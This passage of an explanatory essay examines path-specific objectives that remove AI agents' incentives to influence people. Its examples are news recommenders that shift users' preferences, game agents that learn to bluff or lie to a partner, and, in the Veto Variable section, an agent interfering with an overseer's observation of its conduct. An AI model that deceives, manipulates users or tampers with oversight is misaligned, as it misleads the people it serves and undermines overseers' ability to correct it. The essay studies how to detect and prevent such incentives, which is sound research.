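The agent in the last row acts at random one time in ten, so it sometimes pushes the person by accident. It then takes the short path, which is now open, because its next decision starts from the person's actual position. Farquhar and colleagues consider this flexibility an advantage, since an agent that refused the short path after an accident would have done the same harm for less reward.

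The flexibility also has a drawback. The clumsy agent earns 1.43 and the careful one earns 1, so a company that compared them by actual reward would keep the clumsy one. To prevent this, the company would have to use the path-specific score both to train agents and to choose between them.

The other experiment applies the score to this kind of selection, using Krueger and colleagues' news simulation with population-based training. Farquhar and colleagues treated users' preferences as delicate and users' loyalty to the platform as robust, reasoning that a platform may fairly earn loyalty by providing a good service. They then changed the score that determined which recommenders survived, so that it no longer gave credit for shifting preferences.

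The fixed baseline used each user type's initial preferences, the policy baseline simulated a recommender that picked articles at random, and the state baseline assumed that each type's preference for its favourite topic grew slightly at every step. Over 100 runs, all three slowed the drift in preferences compared with the ordinary score, and the policy baseline did slightly better than the others. Accuracy barely fell, and the calculation added less than 15% to training time.

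The drift didn't stop, however. The simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw, so even a recommender that chose at random changed them. A recommender that predicts well changes users faster because it shows each one the same topics repeatedly, whether or not it has any incentive to change them. Context swapping slowed learning at first, which limited the drift, but it eventually made the recommenders more accurate and produced more drift than the ordinary score.

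Loyalty changed as quickly as before, as the researchers intended. The method therefore wouldn't stop a recommender from making its audience more predictable by driving some people away, an effect Krueger and colleagues had found in the same simulation. To prevent this, a designer would have to treat loyalty as delicate too, but then the recommender would get no credit for bringing people back with good service.

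### Agents that are useful only through influence

*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) tested path-specific objectives in two small games. In one game, a player is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and must either defend or retreat. An opponent sees this choice, but not the player's strength, and decides whether to attack. The player gets 2 points for avoiding an attack and 1 point for defending if strong or retreating if weak.

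Because most players are strong, the opponent's best policy is to attack only those who retreat. A weak player then gets 2 points for bluffing and 1 for retreating, so it bluffs. During training, Sahbane and colleagues removed the causal link from the player's choice to the opponent's decision. The player could no longer gain by influencing the opponent, so it learned to retreat when weak.

In the other game, the player sees a number and sends a report to a partner, who bets on what the number is. The report affects the player's score only through the partner's bet. The player usually scores highest when the bet is correct, but one time in ten it gains more from a particular wrong bet. An ordinary player learns to lie in those cases. If the objective gives no credit for influencing the partner's bet, every report earns the same score, so the player learns neither to lie nor to be honest.

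A language tutor would have the same problem if its designers treated everything in the pupil's mind as delicate, because it would get no credit for teaching. The designers could instead treat only the pupil's interests as delicate, and vocabulary and grammar as robust. That seems workable for a tutor but harder for a general assistant, which is useful largely because it changes what people believe. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that deciding what is delicate is a complicated ethical choice.

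Sahbane and colleagues got better results in the reporting game from "shielding". Training starts with a policy the designers know to be honest, and a better-scoring policy is accepted only if a program finds that it never deceives the partner, using formal definitions of intention and belief. The player learned to report the number truthfully every time, which was the best honest policy. But the program has to check every possible situation, which is feasible in a tiny game but probably not in a conversation. Shielding also requires a definition of the behaviour to avoid, whereas path-specific objectives are meant for cases where designers can't supply one.

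A more selective cut might keep some useful influence. *The Veto Variable* describes a person who watches an agent's conduct and decides whether to overrule it. The agent can affect what the person sees by behaving well or by interfering with the observation directly. The path test flags the incentive in either case because both routes pass through the person's observation. But the routes start with different arrows, so a path-specific objective could in principle cut only the arrow for direct interference and still credit the agent for earning the person's trust.

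This works if the two routes are physically separate, as when an agent can either do its job properly or tamper with a camera. They are much harder to separate in a conversation, because a single reply can both inform and flatter a user. The designer would need a way to tell which part of the change in the user's mind came from each.

### States that are easy to disturb

Farquhar and colleagues say their method makes an agent safe only if the delicate state is also "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to do harm. They compare such a state to a puzzle box, which opens easily if someone presses the right spots in the right order but could be used as a mallet without opening.

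They suggest that political beliefs might be fairly stable, since people are influenced in many directions and can think critically about those influences. The experiment on X gives mixed evidence for this, since opinions on current issues shifted but party identification didn't change significantly. If the feed shifted opinions only as a side effect, a path-specific objective might not have prevented the shift.

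Nobody can prove from a diagram that a state is stable. That would require checking everything an agent might reasonably do, whereas a single harmful side effect is enough to show that the state is unstable. Farquhar and colleagues call stability a contingent, empirical matter of degree, and describe how it could fail for a news feed. If the articles a user finds most interesting also happen to radicalise them, a recommender that ignores its influence on the user will still choose those articles.

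Ignoring influence can even cause harm that an ordinary agent would avoid. Take the earlier version of the click example in which agitation costs the platform clicks, and suppose a writer offers a gentler political post that keeps users calm and gets 0.85 clicks:

| | Real clicks | Score if users are assumed calm |
|---|---|---|
| Original political post | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Gentler political post | 0.85 | 0.85 |

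A platform that counts real clicks switches to the gentler post. A path-specific platform with a calm baseline doesn't, because its score leaves out the clicks lost when users become agitated. It therefore agitates its users and gets fewer clicks. Removing the formal incentive to change users has also removed an incentive to keep them calm.

Clickbait has the same structure, since it erodes users' trust in the feed. If trust is part of the delicate state, a path-specific recommender's objective doesn't count this loss, so the recommender keeps showing clickbait. Carroll and colleagues place Farquhar and colleagues' method among those that judge outcomes by how a person would have developed without the system, and they list clickbait among the cases where such methods can still lead to undesirable influence. Treating trust as robust would solve this problem, but it would also reward the recommender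 for winning trust by questionable means.

### When something else carries the same information

Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman's criticism of the redesign concerns what a learned model will predict for situations that never occur. In their example, a mobile game chooses opponents for new players and earns money when players buy weapons. A new player who loses to someone with an expensive weapon may blame the loss on the weapon and buy one. To prevent this, the designers score each match by what the player would have bought if their ranking of the weapons hadn't changed.

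Suppose the game offers a plain sword and a flashy, more expensive sword that is no better. Losing to an opponent with either one teaches the player how to use a sword, but only losing to the flashy one changes how the player ranks the two. With the original ranking restored, the player is indifferent between them and buys the cheaper one. The game therefore gains nothing from choosing an opponent with the flashy sword, which is what the redesign was meant to achieve.

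Now replace the flashy sword with an equally expensive mace. Players who lose to the mace come to overrate it, but they also learn how to use it. The game's data contain only the first two rows of this table:

| Opponent's weapon | What the player learns to use | Player's ranking | What the player buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sword | Sword | Original | Sword |
| Mace | Mace | Favours the mace | Mace |
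| Mace | Mace | Original | Never observed |

The new score depends on the last row. In one possible model, the player buys the mace because the ranking changed, and would buy the sword under the original ranking. In another, the player buys the mace because they know how to use one, and would still buy it under the original ranking. Both models fit the data perfectly, but with the second, restoring the original ranking doesn't change the predicted purchase, so the game keeps matching players against opponents with maces.

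The original click example has the same gap, because no calm user ever sees a political post. A model trained on the platform's logs could predict 0.80 clicks from a calm user too, just as the earlier analyst thought that political posts were simply more clickable. The path-specific score would then favour political posts, even though the diagram has no path through opinion.

More data may include a few of the missing cases, but Armstrong and Gorman warn that these can be unrepresentative. The only players who lose to a mace without changing their ranking might be people who ignore how powerful weapons are and buy whichever looks best. The game would then choose opponents for everyone based on how these few behave.

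One reply is to treat knowledge as delicate too. Holding both the ranking and the knowledge at their original values leaves the model with no substitute for the ranking. Holtman shows how to redraw the diagram this way, but notes that the more variables designers add, the less able the game is to choose matches that raise revenue. He suggests that designers who want to go that far could more simply pick opponents at random.

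The designers could also create the missing cases, for example by letting some players practise with a mace and then showing them figures proving that it is no better than the sword. These players' purchases would show whether knowledge or ranking was responsible. This would be harder to do with political opinions, because the platform would have to experiment with people's beliefs to learn how to avoid influencing them.

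### User models fitted to past clicks

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) raise a different problem about where the user model comes from. They define agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. To apply this definition to the redesigned recommender, they add a second node for each variable, representing its "mechanism", the rule by which the variable depends on its causes. An arrow between two mechanisms means that changing one would change the other.

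Platforms commonly fit user models to past clicks. If people reacted differently to posts, those clicks would have been different, and so would the model's predictions and the recommender's policy. These dependencies add two arrows that the ordinary diagram doesn't show, one from the mechanism for users' influenced opinions to the mechanism for predicted clicks, and one from there to the recommender's policy.

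In the click example, when political posts agitate people, the past data show 0.80 clicks for political posts and 0.50 for apolitical ones, so the redesigned recommender chooses political posts. If political posts had left people calm, the data would have shown 0.40 and 0.50, and it would have chosen apolitical ones. The recommender therefore shows political posts because they agitate people, even though the path test finds no incentive on opinion. Kenton and colleagues argue that a system that adapts in this way influences users in a goal-directed sense.

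This is a serious objection to using the diagram as a safety check. The same arrows describe a user model that includes the effect of agitation and one that omits it, but only the model that omits it has the intended result. Kenton and colleagues, including Everitt and Farquhar, conclude that designers can rely on such analysis only when the mechanisms for variables other than decisions don't depend on one another. They add that this assumption is often reasonable, but it fails when a developer fits part of the objective to data on how people behave.

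The objection is weaker against path-specific objectives themselves. Kenton and colleagues think the original proposal was probably meant to use the different way of calculating predicted clicks that Farquhar and colleagues describe. If the platform scores political posts by the clicks they would get from a calm user, it compares 0.40 for political posts with 0.50 for apolitical ones and chooses apolitical posts whether or not political posts agitate people. But the 0.40 is hard to obtain, which brings back Armstrong and Gorman's problem.

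Under a policy baseline, a platform's policy can still depend on how users react to the default posts, though not on how they react to the posts it is considering. For example, if apolitical posts were the default and also agitated people, the platform would assume agitated users and choose political posts. This dependence seems much less worrying, because the platform can't exploit it by choosing different posts. But an analyst who only looked for arrows between mechanisms would find one here too.

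The idea also suggests a practical test. A developer could change how simulated users' opinions respond to posts, rebuild the user model from the new data, retrain the recommender and see whether its choices change. If they do, the developer could check which reactions affect them. Unlike the path test, this would detect a recommender whose user model reflected the effects of past influence.

The distinction matters for current methods because some researchers want user models that change with experience. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) trains a recommendation policy on a learned simulator of user engagement. When the researchers altered users' histories, the simulated engagement changed accordingly, which they count as evidence that the simulator captures changes in preference. The policy earned more simulated reward over time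 than an unmodified large language model, Qwen3-235B-A22B.

A model of the user's original opinions is supposed to leave out changes caused by the policy's posts. But if the simulator's history includes posts that the policy selected, an earlier post can change the simulated user and increase later engagement. The simulator then contains the path that *Agent Incentives* set out to remove, and a more realistic simulator would make that path easier to exploit.

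But the same kind of simulator could be useful for a path-specific objective. To score a post, a developer could give the simulator the history the user would have had under a default policy, instead of the one the recommender created. The developer would also have to remove the new post's effect on the user's opinions, and the prediction would still be uncertain. The researchers attribute 48% of the simulator's errors to choices that are inherently random or depend on circumstances it can't observe, and they describe it as a useful stand-in for reward rather than a perfect predictor of what people will do.
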